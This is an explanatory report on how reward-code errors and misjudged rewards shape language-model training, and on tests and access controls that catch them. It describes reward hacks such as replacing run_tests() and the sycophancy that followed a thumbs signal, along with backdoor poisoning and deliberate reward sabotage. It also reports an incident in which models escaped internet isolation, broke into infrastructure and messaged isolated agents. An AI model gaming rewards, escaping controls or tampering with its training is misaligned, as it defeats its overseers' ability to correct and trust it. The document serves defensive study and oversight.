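Some reward failures are coding errors, where the code does something its author did not intend. Examples include the 2019 sign flip and the accidents that exposed chains of thought to graders at Anthropic and OpenAI. A reviewer who knows what the code is meant to do can find such an error by checking whether it does that, without predicting how the policy will behave.

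Other failures come from misjudged rewards, where the code does what its author intended but the policy responds in a way the author did not foresee. OpenAI meant to reward a playful style, and the model started mentioning goblins. OpenAI says it also added the thumbs signal deliberately and expected it to help. A reviewer who compares such a change with its description will find that they match.

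The same diff can contain either kind of failure. If the person who made the second edit meant to type 0.15, the weight of 1.5 is a coding error, and a description that mentions a smaller weight would reveal it. If that person chose 1.5 because earlier models explained their answers poorly, there is no coding error to find, and the remaining question is whether 1.5 is a wise choice.

Review can catch coding errors but often doesn't. About half of the reviewers in the 2021 experiment missed an ordinary bug planted in 140 lines of code. OpenAI discovered its exposed chains of thought by scanning past runs, so any earlier review of that code had not prevented the exposure. Redwood Research considers good processes for dealing with such errors especially important as human oversight "becomes spread thin" over growing amounts of AI labor. The falling rate of human review at the company that He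 and colleagues studied illustrates this concern.

Some coding errors are also easier to detect afterward than others. The 2019 model's output was so extreme that anyone who read it would notice. If an error lets the grader see the model's reasoning, the final answers may still look normal, so careful code review before the run is more valuable.

The distinction works only if "intention" means what the code should calculate. If it also covers how the finished model should behave, every failure described here departed from intention. For example, OpenAI's own guide for its models prohibited sycophancy, so the April 2025 model departed from the company's intention even though the thumbs signal, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, calculated what its developers wanted. A reviewer can check the calculation by reading the diff, but has to test a model to check its behavior.

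Many grader flaws fall between the two categories. The answer checker that accepted 20,001 in place of 20,000 applied exactly the tolerance its author wrote, but the author presumably never thought about large numbers. The environment that let a policy replace the function `run_tests()` worked properly for any program that did not replace it. Like the missing check for negative amounts in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, these flaws affect only inputs that the code's author did not imagine. A reader could find such a flaw by imagining those inputs, but most reviewers in that experiment did not, even after a warning. A review that only compares the code with its description would probably miss these flaws, even though they are visible in the code.

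The most serious objection is that a reviewer who understands incentives could have predicted the sycophancy from a single line that added the thumbs signal. Knowing either the experiments by Williams and colleagues or the staff warnings that The Wall Street Journal reported would have been enough to predict more flattery. Reviewers should therefore ask what code will encourage, even when it works as intended.

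But predicting that the change would push the model toward flattery would not have settled whether to approve it. Users also give a thumbs-up to useful replies, and OpenAI had another reward signal that restrained sycophancy. As in the invented example with two signals, flattery would earn more reward only if user feedback were weighted above some threshold, and nobody could find that threshold by reading the code.

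Even the direction of the goblin reward's effect was hard to predict. A reviewer could have expected a reward for playful language to produce more of it, as intended. But the reviewer would have needed to see which outputs the reward scored highly to expect goblins in particular. Knowing about incentives can therefore help reviewers foresee the effects of some misjudged rewards, but only where people have already learned what a signal tends to encourage.

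Even a reviewer who knows enough to object to a change may hesitate to do so. Objecting to training on thumbs ratings means questioning the design of the reward, and the Google developers Sadowski and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether code review was the right place to discuss design. Some teams expected most of the design to be complete before the first review. On such a team, a reviewer who doubts that thumbs ratings are a good reward signal may comment only on how the code implements them.

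## Tests that measure what a reward change does

A reviewer who cannot predict the effect of a reward change can ask its author to measure it. Some tests need no training because they use responses the policy has already generated. Others compare training runs or finished models, which takes more compute.

### Rescoring old responses

The simplest test is to score a fixed set of responses with the old and new rewards, then list the pairs whose order flips. The table shows the results of this test for the edit that raised the rubric weight in the invented reward function from 0.5 to 1.5. All six responses answer the same prompt and have one answer label.

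| Response | Answer | Criteria met | Old reward | New reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | correct | 4 of 4 | 1.60 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Q | correct | 1 of 4 | 1.23 | 1.48 | +0.25 |
| R | correct | 0 of 4 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| S | wrong | 4 of 4 | 0.60 | 1.60 | +1.00 |
| T | wrong | 3 of 4 | 0.48 | 1.23 | +0.75 |
| U | wrong | 0 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Three of the 15 pairs change order. S, a wrong answer, now scores higher than the correct answers Q and R, and T, also wrong, now scores higher than R. The reviewer can read those pairs side by side and decide whether the new order is acceptable.

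A list of flips does not show how far training will move the policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested a way to forecast this from the same scores:

change in a behavior ≈ κ × average over prompts of Cov(f, new reward − old reward)

Here f measures the behavior in each response, such as its length or whether its answer is correct (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). Cov is the covariance across responses to the same prompt, and it is positive if responses with more of the behavior tend to gain more reward from the edit. The factor κ reflects how far training goes, and early in a run it is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps.

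The formula follows from a single small update, which multiplies each response's probability by about 1 + η × advantage, where η is the size of the update. The average of f therefore changes by η times the average of f × advantage, which equals the covariance of f with the reward because advantages average zero. Subtracting the covariance for the old reward from the covariance for the new one gives the covariance of f with the change in reward.

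If the policy produces the six responses in the table equally often, correctness has a covariance of 0.23 with the old reward and 0.19 with the new one. Training on the new reward would still make correct answers more common, but the initial push toward them would be about 18% weaker.

Wang and colleagues altered reward models to value features such as headers, list markers and closing summaries more or less. They trained a small language model from six starting points and fixed every forecast before the 54 runs began. With two of the eight altered reward models, responses grew until many hit the length limit, and a rule set in advance excluded those runs from the main analysis. For the other six, 20 of the 24 forecasts had the same direction at every starting point, and all 20 were right after 200 steps. The forecasts also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, list markers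 and length.

An alternative forecast, based on how much the score drops when someone deletes a feature from a response, explained only 50%. It missed nearly all of the change in length, because longer responses had also gained reward unintentionally. The covariance method includes such side effects, but only for behaviors that someone thinks to measure, so OpenAI could not have used it to predict the goblins unless someone had counted them.

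The method also worked when Wang and colleagues replaced the whole reward model, as developers often do. Using values of κ from the first experiment, it explained 66% of the size of the changes. Sampling, scoring and reward-model training took less than 100 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) in total, compared with about 2,950 for the reinforcement learning runs.

### Checking what reaches the grader

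Rescoring can also show whether a grader responds to the policy's reasoning. Redwood Research suggests taking random rollouts, editing only the chain of thought, and scoring them again. If the grader always gives the same score to the same input, any change in score shows that the chain of thought affects the grade. A judge model's scores vary even on the same input, so the developer has to compare the change with the variation between repeated scores of an unedited rollout. Adding an admission of cheating would probably be a more sensitive test than rephrasing a sentence.

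A judge may also see the model's reasoning but give it little weight. To measure how much the reasoning affects the scores, Redwood Research proposes dividing the average difference between scores with and without it by the standard deviation of rewards over the run. As a rough guide, if the reasoning's effect on rewards varies one ten-thousandth as much as the rewards themselves, a million rollouts might change the reasoning as much as 100 rollouts graded entirely on it. Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against this kind of scaling, but thinks reinforcement learning teams at the leading laboratories probably know much more about it.

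Reading the grader's inputs is more direct. Redwood Research estimates that inspecting 100 random inputs would probably have exposed the larger of Anthropic's two errors, if the reader knew the model's reasoning should not be there. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. At 5.1%, Anthropic's later estimate for Mythos Preview, the chance is still 99.5%.

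The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so a check of 100 inputs would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 inputs. Redwood Research suggests sampling more heavily from influential parts of training, such as the end, where that error was concentrated. Another option is to run one rollout in every environment and read what its grader receives. This would catch a fault that affects every rollout in an environment, even if the training run rarely uses that environment.

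Such checks can prevent an error from carrying over into later models. The accidental exposures at OpenAI affected GPT-5.1 Instant through GPT-5.4 Instant and several other models.

### Searching for exploits

Developers can also write responses that deserve a low score and check that they get one before a training run starts. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, did this for a reward meant to improve a model that reasons in Greek. Their 28 attacks included bare answers without reasoning, long strings of possible answers, numbers cut off halfway, and English text hidden in code blocks.

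The attacks exposed three exploits in the draft reward. In one, fluent Greek text with no calculations earned full marks. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then made several parts of the reward depend on whether the reasoning contained an intermediate value other than the answer. While auditing their answer checker for use as a reward, they also found that it misread Greek numbers. In Greek, seventeen thousand five hundred is written as 17.500, which the checker read as 17.5. Of six answers written this way, the checker had marked five correct ones wrong.

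Attacks like these call the reward function directly, so they cannot show whether the training program gives it the right inputs. In a pilot run, the field with the user's instruction never reached the reward function, so the part of the reward for obeying it was always zero, and no error appeared. The training program now won't start if the data for that run contain no such instructions, and it checks afterward that they reached the reward function.

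A written list covers only the exploits that someone has imagined. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for exploits by training a "Hacker" policy to find weaknesses in a fixed reward model. A second model learns to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The static leak audit described earlier takes less compute to find weak test suites, because it uses only an untrained policy's programs.

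### Distances between reward functions

Researchers have also tried to express the difference between two reward functions as one number that limits how differently the resulting policies can perform. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced such a distance, called EPIC. It first removes potential-based shaping, which does not change the best policy, by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′ with:

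C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If someone adds shaping of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the average changes by exactly the opposite amount, so C stays the same. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

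distance = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they differ only by shaping, an added constant or a positive multiplier, and 1 if one is the exact reverse of the other.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two reward functions limits regret, which is the reward lost under the first function when a policy maximizes the second. The guarantee applies only if the chosen transitions include those that each function's best policy would make, so it does not apply when the second function's best policy does something the set leaves out.

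*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees low regret, and a large one guarantees that some choice the second reward favors has high regret under the first. In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, one STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

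These guarantees are hard to use for language models. The proofs assume a finite number of states, and in text generation each possible text so far is a state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that calculating EPIC exactly requires access to every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. EPIC also samples states at random, so it would pair unrelated texts, and there is no reason to expect a reward model to score a jump from one to the other sensibly.

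Sampled estimates of the distance between two rewards can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared two rewards that differed only by shaping, and the estimate was about 0.9 when the true distance was 0. The estimates did correctly rank several rewards by how much they differed from the original.

A simplified version is easy to calculate for language models by subtracting each prompt's mean reward and correlating what remains. For the six responses in the table, the correlation is 0.82 and the distance 0.30. A reviewer can't tell from that distance that wrong answers overtook correct ones, so the list of flipped pairs is more useful.

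### Paired training runs

In a paired run, developers train two copies of a policy with the same prompts, settings and random seed, one on the old reward and one on the new. If the change involves a retrained reward model, retraining alone could affect the result. Wang and colleagues therefore compared their altered reward models with a "placebo" retrained in the same way but with labels that preserved the original model's preferences.

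Kirouane and Petrocheilos also included a run with random rewards, and had decided in advance to withdraw any result that this run reproduced. Before reinforcement learning, their model left out the requested answer line in 24.1% of responses. A reward for correctness, format and finishing on time cut this to 2.5%, while random rewards cut it only to 22.1%. Each of the four runs took about 78 GPU-hours.

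Accuracy also rose by more than three points in the runs with real rewards, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not claim this as a gain. They had earlier repeated one supervised training run with three random seeds, and its scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They give a formula for the number of runs that each version needs:

runs per version ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ Δ)²

σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and Δ is the difference to detect. The two constants give a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per version, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. If reinforcement learning were equally noisy and each run took 78 GPU-hours, detecting the larger difference would take about 1,700 GPU-hours across both versions.

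Some behaviors can be measured with far fewer runs. All three seeds produced models that reasoned in Greek, with a median length of 132–152 words, but the share of responses without the answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. One pair of runs can therefore be enough to measure a behavior that varies little between seeds, but it can mislead when the behavior varies a lot.

Logging each reward signal separately helps explain differences between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos stored every rollout with its score on each part of the reward, so they could trace a suspicious number to the text that produced it.

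Developers also need a held-out measure, one the policy is not trained to raise. Wang and colleagues scored the outputs with two stronger reward models that were not used in training. Late in the runs, the original reward model's average score differed from the placebo run's by at most 0.02 standard deviations, while the stronger models' average fell by up to 0.22.

These measurements help during a run only if someone has the authority to stop it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set conditions for stopping in advance, such as responses more than doubling in length, or reward rising while more responses lacked the answer line. None of these conditions occurred. An automatic stop could also have worked during OpenAI's 2019 sign flip, when the researchers were asleep. A monitor can also give warning. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment with a coding agent, the two reward hacks that affected nearly all environments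 appeared as large spikes in the monitor's results during training.

### Comparing the finished models

After training, developers can run the same behavior evaluations on the old and new models. The evaluations should include behaviors that the change was not supposed to affect. Beigi and colleagues found that a policy trained to exploit weaknesses in code grading also became more sycophantic, although nothing had directly rewarded sycophancy, and coding tests alone would have missed the increase.

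Retesting the old model is safer than reusing its earlier score. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos retested the old model, 1.1% of responses appeared to lack an answer line, instead of about 24%. A default setting had turned off the model's reasoning, so they discarded the results. Without the retest, they could have credited the new reward with an improvement that came from the setting.

Developers can also give both models the same prompts and search for differences in wording, length or tone without deciding in advance what to look for. Detecting small differences requires many responses. In Meta's experiment with Love Reactions, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight. Detecting that difference with 90% probability takes about 1,700 responses from each model. Testing 10,000 different words at the 5% significance level would also produce about 500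 false alarms, so a search that broad needs a stricter threshold and more responses.

Some failures appear only in real use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find and diagnose unknown problems from how users respond. This can reveal failures the earlier tests missed, but only after the model has reached users.

### Behavior that appears late

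Old responses may not contain the behavior that a new reward will produce. Wang and colleagues' forecasts used 3,200 responses from each starting point. Before training, a small model tried to replace `run_tests()` in 0.09% of attempts, a rate that would produce about three examples in a sample of that size. A behavior that occurs in 0.01% of responses would be absent from 73% of such samples, and its estimated covariance in those samples would be zero however large its reward. Adding handwritten exploits shows how the new reward would score them, but not whether the policy will discover them.

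Short runs can also mislead. Wang and colleagues ranked six reward edits by their effect on the gap between the original reward model's score and the stronger models' scores. After 20–30 steps, the forecast ranking nearly matched the observed one, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160–200, the correlation was −0.77, so a team that stopped after 30 steps would have ranked the edits wrongly. The ranking also reversed when they repeated the experiment with GRPO, but not when they replaced the whole reward model.

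The policy moved furthest from its starting point after edits that reduced the reward for headers. In a later experiment that lowered the reward for headers and list markers, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled by step 400 with one KL penalty and reversed with a weaker one. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking the KL divergence and repeating the forecast with responses from a checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved partway through training.

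Longer runs take a lot of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes tests of training methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. The first comparisons used 3,500–4,000 GPU-hours, because some choices made training unstable beyond that point. Later runs used 16,000 GPU-hours, and the researchers used the first half of each run to predict performance on mathematics problems in the second half. An unwanted behavior may not change as smoothly during training as that performance did.

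### Ten changes and 1,024 combinations

Developers often test changes separately and then merge them, as OpenAI did before the April 2025 update. Ten changes form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, including the one with no changes. Developers can use fewer runs by training a baseline, a version with all ten changes, and ten versions that each leave one out. These 12 runs show whether the merged version behaves badly and whether removing any single change fixes it.

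The table shows how much compute these plans would need, based on published figures per run. The third figure comes from *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reports about 32,000 GPU-hours for 324 runs. The totals are approximate, and the projects used different models and processors.

| Source of the price | GPU-hours per run | 12 runs | 45 pairs | 1,024 combinations |
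|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 200 steps | 14 | 170 | 640 | 15,000 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 78 | 940 | 3,500 | 80,000 |
| *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | 99 | 1,200 | 4,400 | 101,000 |
| *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, longer runs | 16,000 | 192,000 | 720,000 | 16 million |

A fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection of combinations rather than all of them. Wang and colleagues varied four features, each with a high or a low setting, and trained eight of the 16 possible combinations, with each feature high in half of the eight. Training only eight made some joint effects impossible to separate. For example, an effect of changing headers and list markers together would look the same as an effect of changing summaries and resource lists together. For ten changes, a standard design with 32 runs also leaves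 some joint effects impossible to separate, and separating the effects of all 45 pairs takes 128 runs.

If the ten changes affect only the weights of existing reward signals, developers can check every combination without training. They store each response's score on each signal, then recalculate the total reward for all 1,024 combinations and list the pairs of responses whose order flips. This would catch the case where three small bonuses together put agreeable responses ahead of plain ones. It would not work for changes to training data or memory, which were both part of the April update, because those changes can alter the responses themselves.

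## Who may change reward code, and how changes are recorded

A test can expose a bad reward change only if someone runs it on the code that the training run will use, and anyone who sabotages that code has no reason to request a test. The failures described so far were mistakes or good-faith choices, but an employee, contractor, intruder or AI agent could also make a harmful change deliberately with only write access, meaning permission to change the files.

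### Why reward code attracts concern

A deliberate change could be as short as an accidental one, perhaps an edit to a single reward weight. It can still affect many tasks, because they share the same code. Almost every such edit has a plausible innocent explanation, since researchers adjust weights and rubrics all the time. A typing error leaves the same diff as sabotage, so an investigator who has only the diff can't tell whether the change was deliberate.

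Employees often need write access for their work. Contractors may be able to change reward code without any access to the laboratory's repository, because outside vendors write many of the environments and graders that laboratories train on. An intruder has to take over someone's account or exploit a weakness in a shared service.

AI agents already write much of the code at some companies, and they can also gain access that nobody meant to give them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026, models got past the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face. They also wrote files to an internal service for software packages and used it to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant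 to isolate from each other. The report does not mention any change to reward code, but it shows that a list of authorized users may not include every person or AI agent that can write to a shared system.

Someone with write access who wants to instill a particular behavior cannot predict a change's effect any better than a reviewer can, because the outcome depends on the policy's initial behavior and on every other reward signal. Damaging a model is easier, but ordinary evaluations are more likely to detect the damage.

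### Comparison with poisoned training data

An attacker can tamper with a model by changing its reward code or by poisoning its training data with malicious documents. The usual aim of poisoning is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. The largest dataset in the study was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the necessary share of poisoned text was roughly 43 times smaller. Souly, Rando and colleagues found the same pattern when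 they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

| | Poisoned documents | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to get text into the training data, which may only require publishing it online | Write access to private code, or to a vendor's graders |
| Size of the change | A nearly constant number of documents | Sometimes one line |
| What the model can learn | Behavior that the documents demonstrate, even if it is new to the model | Behavior that the policy already shows sometimes, or can approach in small rewarded steps |
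| Exposure during training | A tiny share of the text | Up to every rollout |
| What defenders must check | An enormous dataset | A short list of files, some of them unreadable |

The main obstacle to changing a reward is getting write access, so access controls can protect reward code more effectively than text from the public web. Defenders also have far fewer files to secure.

The two risks overlap in the reward model, which learns from comparisons or ratings. Someone who can corrupt those labels could change what the model rewards without editing any code. Souly and colleagues studied backdoors in language models, so their result does not show how many corrupted labels a reward model could tolerate.

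### Approval by a second person

Most code-hosting systems can block a change until someone other than its author approves it. Requiring this approval would stop an employee acting alone or an intruder with one stolen account, but not two people working together. An approver may also miss the problem, as many reviewers did in the experiments by Braz and colleagues, even though no author was trying to mislead them.

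A stricter rule bars anyone who writes reward changes for a run from approving any for the same run. This prevents two teammates from approving each other's edits and gives the decision to someone whose work does not depend on the run's score. But an outsider knows the files less well, which the programmers surveyed by Bacchelli and Bird associated with shallower feedback.

Both rules need adjusting for AI agents. If the system treats an agent as a separate author, one person can approve a change they directed the agent to write. The company should count an agent and the person directing it as one party. It should also decide whether an AI reviewer's approval can ever replace a human's for this kind of code.

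### Hashes, signatures and run records

Requiring approval for changes to a code repository doesn't protect files stored elsewhere, and reward models are usually stored elsewhere because they are so large. The approved configuration can instead include a cryptographic hash of the reward model, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing even one digit of the file changes the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash is infeasible in practice. The training program can recompute the hash at startup and exit if it doesn't match the approved one. This would stop a run from using a reward model that someone had replaced under the same name, which might otherwise leave no diff.

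A digital signature also shows who approved the file. The approver signs the hash with a private key, and the training program checks the signature with a matching public key. Without the private key, an intruder who overwrites the file can't produce a valid signature for the replacement. Rubrics can be signed the same way, so replacing "corrects" with "responds respectfully to" would invalidate the signature. The company also has to protect the keys and the code that checks signatures, because anyone who controls either could get an altered file accepted.

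A run record ties each training run to the exact versions it used. An invented record might look like this:

```yaml
run: chat-rl-0412
code_version: 9f3c1e7
reward_model_hash: 4b1d...c2
rubrics_hash: a07e...91
judge_model: judge-large, version of 2026-10-03
settings: {W_RUBRIC: 0.5, W_FORMAT: 0.1, kl_coefficient: 0.001}
launched_by: researcher A
approved_by: researcher B
edits_during_run:
  - {step: 3000, max_length: 16000 to 32000, approved_by: researcher B}
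```

The training program should record its settings after it has applied every default, command-line option and environment variable. If it only copied the configuration file, the record would miss a reward weight that someone changed at launch. The record should also include the judge model's exact version, because a provider can update a model without changing its name.

A record helps people find a bad change, though it doesn't prevent one. If a new model behaves strangely, developers can compare its record with the previous model's and list everything that changed. They can also search for other runs that used the same reward model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an OpenAI guideline that training pipelines should make it easy to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading. Developers could then undo the effects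 of its outputs if necessary. A record of later uses would have been useful for the goblin habit, since examples containing creature words went into the training data for a later model.

Edits during a run need their own rule, because checks made at the start can miss a change at step 3,000. Banning such edits would be too strict, since DeepSeek had a legitimate reason to double the maximum rollout length partway through its run. Developers can instead save a checkpoint, stop the run, get the edit approved, and resume under a new entry in the record. If the new reward causes problems, they can return to that checkpoint.

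Developers can also test whether a run used the approved code by recomputing the rewards for a random sample of stored rollouts with that code and comparing the results with the logged scores. A test suite or answer checker should give identical scores, while a judge model's scores will vary a little. If an unapproved change altered 1% of the rewards, a sample of 300 rollouts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered reward. The comparison works only if nobody can rewrite the stored rollouts or scores.

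### Approved changes can still be harmful

An approval proves who agreed to a change, and a signature proves that the file is the one they approved, but neither is evidence of how the change will affect the model. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the people who added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal to GPT-4o were authorized to do so. Even if their change had passed every control described above, with a second approver, a valid signature and a complete record, the model could still have become sycophantic.

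A company can require behavioral test results before approving each important change. The approver then signs the results together with the exact version that produced them. This prevents an author from testing one version and training on another, though the tests may still miss the behavior that matters.

### The Grok prompt change

The closest public case of an unauthorized change involved a system prompt. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gave responses on the social network X that included theories about a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had modified Grok's prompt without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company admitted that its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident", but did not name the person responsible or explain how they had avoided review.

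Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change to the prompt and promised additional checks on employees who modify it. xAI had already blamed an unauthorized modification for a similar incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

xAI had a review process, but its systems evidently let a prompt go live without it. A rule of this kind is reliable only if the software that deploys a prompt, or starts a training run, refuses any version without a valid approval.

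xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone can inspect changes. Publication helps only if the published prompt is the one in use. It would also be hard to extend to reward code, which companies usually keep private and which a model could learn to exploit if it appeared in training data.

A system prompt change is much easier to reverse than training. Once xAI restores the old prompt, new conversations use it, and the model's weights are the same as before. Training on a changed reward alters the weights, so developers have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training since then, or try to train the behavior away, which may leave traces. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to put an earlier GPT-4o back into service, even though that model was already finished. A bad prompt is also likely to affect public responses immediately, as Grok's did, while a bad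 reward may affect training for weeks before anyone outside the company uses the model.

### What guidance and company commitments cover

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) gives voluntary recommendations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommends keeping reward models and training pipelines, among other items, in secure storage where each person or tool has only the access it needs. It also recommends storing reward models separately from AI models and data, and checking the integrity and origin of any reward model acquired from outside.

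Other recommendations in Booth and colleagues' profile cover most of the controls described above, but don't always apply them to rewards. They say that code review policies should include the code for AI models and related components, and that developers should track the origin of a model and its components, including the libraries, frameworks and pipelines used to build it. Booth and colleagues treat human-written and AI-generated code alike because they assume all code needs evaluation before use. However, they recommend approval by several people only for model weights. They don't mention graders or rubrics, so a company has to decide for itself whether these are model elements whose integrity needs protection.

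Guidance from the research organization RAND focuses on protecting model weights, mainly from theft. It defines five security levels, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind relate their safeguards to these levels. Some defenses against theft, such as limiting who can enter a training cluster, would also make it harder for an intruder to edit a reward. They would do less against an employee who is allowed to edit it.

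Company safety policies have a similar emphasis. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison by an organization that evaluates AI models, lists weight security as an element of 11 companies' policies. Many commitments take effect only when a model reaches a certain capability level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. A reward change that makes a chatbot flatter its users could cause harm even if the model stays far below such a threshold.

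OpenAI has since proposed rules for training itself. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the details for a Chinese financial news site:

- The documentation should cover dataset review by people and automated tools, adjustments to graders, and the repair of environments that allow reward hacking.
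- A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- The company keeps records of agents' interactions in a form that nobody can alter.

These guidelines come closer to covering reward code than the older commitments do, and the dissenting report gives someone the specific job of finding problems. But the veto applies to a run as a whole, so a leader who approves a run may never see a reward weight that someone edits two weeks later. The guidelines call for a plan to pause affected runs if a new problem could invalidate the safety case, and OpenAI could treat an unreviewed reward edit as such a problem. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published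 them.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞, models in internal use can reach OpenAI's source code and infrastructure, which the company considers a major increase in risk. OpenAI monitors all internal use of frontier models. Employees who use its coding agent, Codex, must by default also use a tool that checks potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user.

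OpenAI built a central system for research runs that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. A job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Stopping a job took much longer on September 20, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours.

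These safeguards would help against an AI agent that tampered with reward code. They offer less protection against an employee who changes a reward weight by hand, because they mainly cover what models do. Companies may have stricter internal rules for such edits, but the commitments described here include no specific promise that a second person will approve every change to a reward.

### Research speed and where to start

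Controls on reward code slow down research that depends on frequent changes. At Google, half of code reviews took less than four hours. If a researcher tried ten reward weights one after another and waited four hours for each approval, they would spend 40 hours waiting, a full working week. Reviewers who constantly receive such requests may also start approving them without much thought.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that securing the company's research environments caused "great cost and delays". Monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to generate their output. These burdens came from isolating and monitoring models. Requiring a second approval for a reward edit should be far less burdensome, but commercial pressure can work against even easy controls. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored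 employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes two employees who raised concerns months before the July incident, and executives who told them that tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep releases on time.

A company can limit the delay by requiring approval only for production runs, which train the models it intends to release. Researchers could then change rewards freely in small experiments and seek approval once, for the version they want to use in production. The approver would compare that version with the one used in the last production run, which makes the combined effect of many small edits easier to see.

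The weakness of this approach is that experiments can affect production. A reward model trained in an experiment may later score a production run, and an experimental model's outputs may become training examples. Anything that moves into production therefore needs a record of where it came from, even if nobody had to approve the experiment. Experimental models can also be dangerous without reaching production. The model most active in OpenAI's July incident was a research model the company did not plan to release. Isolation and monitoring address that danger better than approval of reward edits does.

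Another way is to start by requiring a second approval for changes to the files that affect the most tasks, which are shared graders, the code that passes text to them, and the weights that combine reward signals. The research on false positives supports this choice, because errors did the most damage when they earned reward across many prompts. A grader for a single task affects much less of a run and may need dozens of revisions, so approving each revision twice would take more reviewer time and prevent less damage.

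Starting with shared files leaves some gaps. Anthropic's largest accidental exposure of reasoning to graders occurred only in certain kinds of environment, but the company first estimated that it affected about 8% of training episodes. Priority should depend on how many training episodes a file affects, regardless of where the file is in the codebase.

The most practical combination is to require independent approval for widely used reward code in production runs and to keep automatic records for every run. If a run later goes wrong, its developers will at least know exactly which reward it used. Recording adds little delay, since even a reward model with 70 billion parameters takes only minutes to hash. Urgent repairs can go ahead with one person's approval if they are marked in the record and a second person reviews them within a day.
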